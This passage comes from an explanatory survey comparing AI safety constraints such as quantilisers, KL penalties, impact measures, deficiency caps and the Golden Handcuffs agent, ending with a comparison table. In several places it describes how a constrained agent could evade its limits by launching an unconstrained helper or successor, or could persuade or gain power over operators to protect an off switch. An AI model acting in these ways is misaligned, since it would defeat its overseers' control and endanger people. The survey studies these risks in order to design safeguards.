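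These constructions are toy examples, and a long list of auxiliary goals would make them harder to build. Armstrong replies that an intelligent agent would also have many more ways to act, and that it only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. In the discussion of his essay, one commenter expected any robust solution to depend on details of the environment, much as people weigh many factors when deciding who is responsible for a child's actions. Another disagreed and considered responsibility a distraction from measuring impact. The AUP experiments did not settle the question because none tested an agent that could program a helper.

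A quantiliser's bound already covers harm caused by any helper it starts. Suppose a single command would start an unconstrained AI that always causes a catastrophe, and that command has probability 2^-80 under P. A 1% quantiliser sends it with probability at most 100 × 2^-80, or about 8 in 10^23. An agent with the same KL divergence from P could send it about 9% of the time.

A deficiency cap of 100 bits would allow an agent to send the command every time. P already gives the consequences of the command a total probability of at least 2^-80, so those outcomes will rarely have a deficiency much above 80 bits, however strange they look. These figures assume that the command is rare under P, which may not be true if P describes machine learning engineers.

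Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the Golden Handcuffs agent might also create an unconstrained successor. The safety theorem covers the act of creating one if a simple program can recognise that act from the agent's record of actions and observations. But many software agents launch programs routinely, and it may be hard to write a short test that separates a dangerous successor from an ordinary script.

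Ebtekar and Cohen also compare their Golden Handcuffs agent with an agent that has an off switch and plans as if nobody will ever press it. That agent has no direct reason to protect the switch, but if it learns that its operators expect the switch to work, it may see this as a vulnerability and try to persuade or gain power over them. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise plans as if it will never hand over to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal, so a mentor can take over and redirect the agent or shut it down.

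### Tasks that nobody in the reference can do

A quantiliser is poorly suited to tasks such as curing cancer, where the plan has to be one that people would almost never produce.

In the 1,000-bit model, suppose the plans that solve the task rank just below the catastrophic ones, which make up one plan in 65,536. The designer picks the smallest q that includes all the plans that solve the task.

| Share of plans that solve the task | Probability of success | Probability of catastrophe |
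|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| One in 1,000 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 87% | 13% |
| One in a million | 6% | 94% |

A larger q reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so it cannot improve the odds of success relative to catastrophe. Under these pessimistic assumptions, a quantiliser is useful only if good plans are much more common than catastrophic ones. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that no selection method can avoid this problem without more information about which plans are harmful.

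A KL penalty is more permissive. Making a one-in-a-million plan certain takes about 20 bits, which a developer might well allow. But making a catastrophe certain in this model takes only 16 bits, so a budget large enough for that plan also allows the catastrophe. A deficiency cap of 100 bits gives up even less performance, since the agent can choose at random from the top 2^-90 of plans, or about one in 10^27. That would be enough for many tasks far beyond human ability, but the cap does not exclude catastrophes of ordinary rarity.

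Impact measures do not require anyone to have done the task before. Naiff and Goel discuss a challenge from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. No human could do this, so a quantiliser based on human behaviour would have no suitable plan to choose. An AI with an impact penalty could do it if the side effects were small. But the penalty would hold back an AI whose task required a large change.

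Naiff and Goel question whether designers who gradually lowered β would notice when they had gone too far, because the AI might foresee long-term effects that the designers could not. They suggest treating impact like financial risk, which investors accept only for a sufficient return. For example, an AI should not restrain someone it only suspects of planning a crime, because the impact is large and the benefit doubtful. This gives designers a way to compare actions, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of the benefit, which they already lacked.

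The Golden Handcuffs agent would probably fail the strawberry challenge because no mentor could set a precedent for it, but it gives up much less in familiar situations.

Competition makes these losses more serious. Kosoy acknowledges that an AI limited to short, human-like improvements might lose to an unaligned AI without limits, but she thinks the limited AI might still be good enough.

### The constraints side by side

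In the table, quantilisation and KL penalties apply to whole policies. "Computable" means a program could enforce the constraint, at least approximately, on a realistic task.

| Constraint | What it bounds | What designers must trust | Computable? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The probability of any event, at 1/q times its probability under P | That serious harm is rare enough under P | Yes, by sampling, unless q is very small | Proofs; three simulated tasks, with mixed results against plain imitation |
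| KL penalty | The average logarithm of the density ratio | The reference policy and the choice of β | Yes | Standard in RLHF, but agents can exploit a learned reference |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states | The average density ratio | That the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy | Yes, with an extra neural network | Did at least as well as a KL penalty in five tasks |
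| Penalty on a list of facts about the world | Changes in the probabilities of those facts | The list and the AI's own predictions | Possibly, if the AI can predict millions of variables | Thought experiments |
| Relative reachability and future tasks | Losses in what the agent can still do | The baseline and the choice of states that matter | Exactly only in small worlds | Small gridworlds |
| AUP | Changes in how well the agent can pursue chosen goals | The null action, the chosen goals and the absence of helpers | Yes, with learned estimates | Small gridworlds and SafeLife |
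| Deficiency cap | Events far less probable under P than their descriptions are short | P and the choice of programming language | No, although a program can prove some violations | Proofs, but no tests as a safety constraint |
| Golden Handcuffs | Simple events that no mentor has yet triggered | The mentors, in any situation the agent creates | No | Proofs only |
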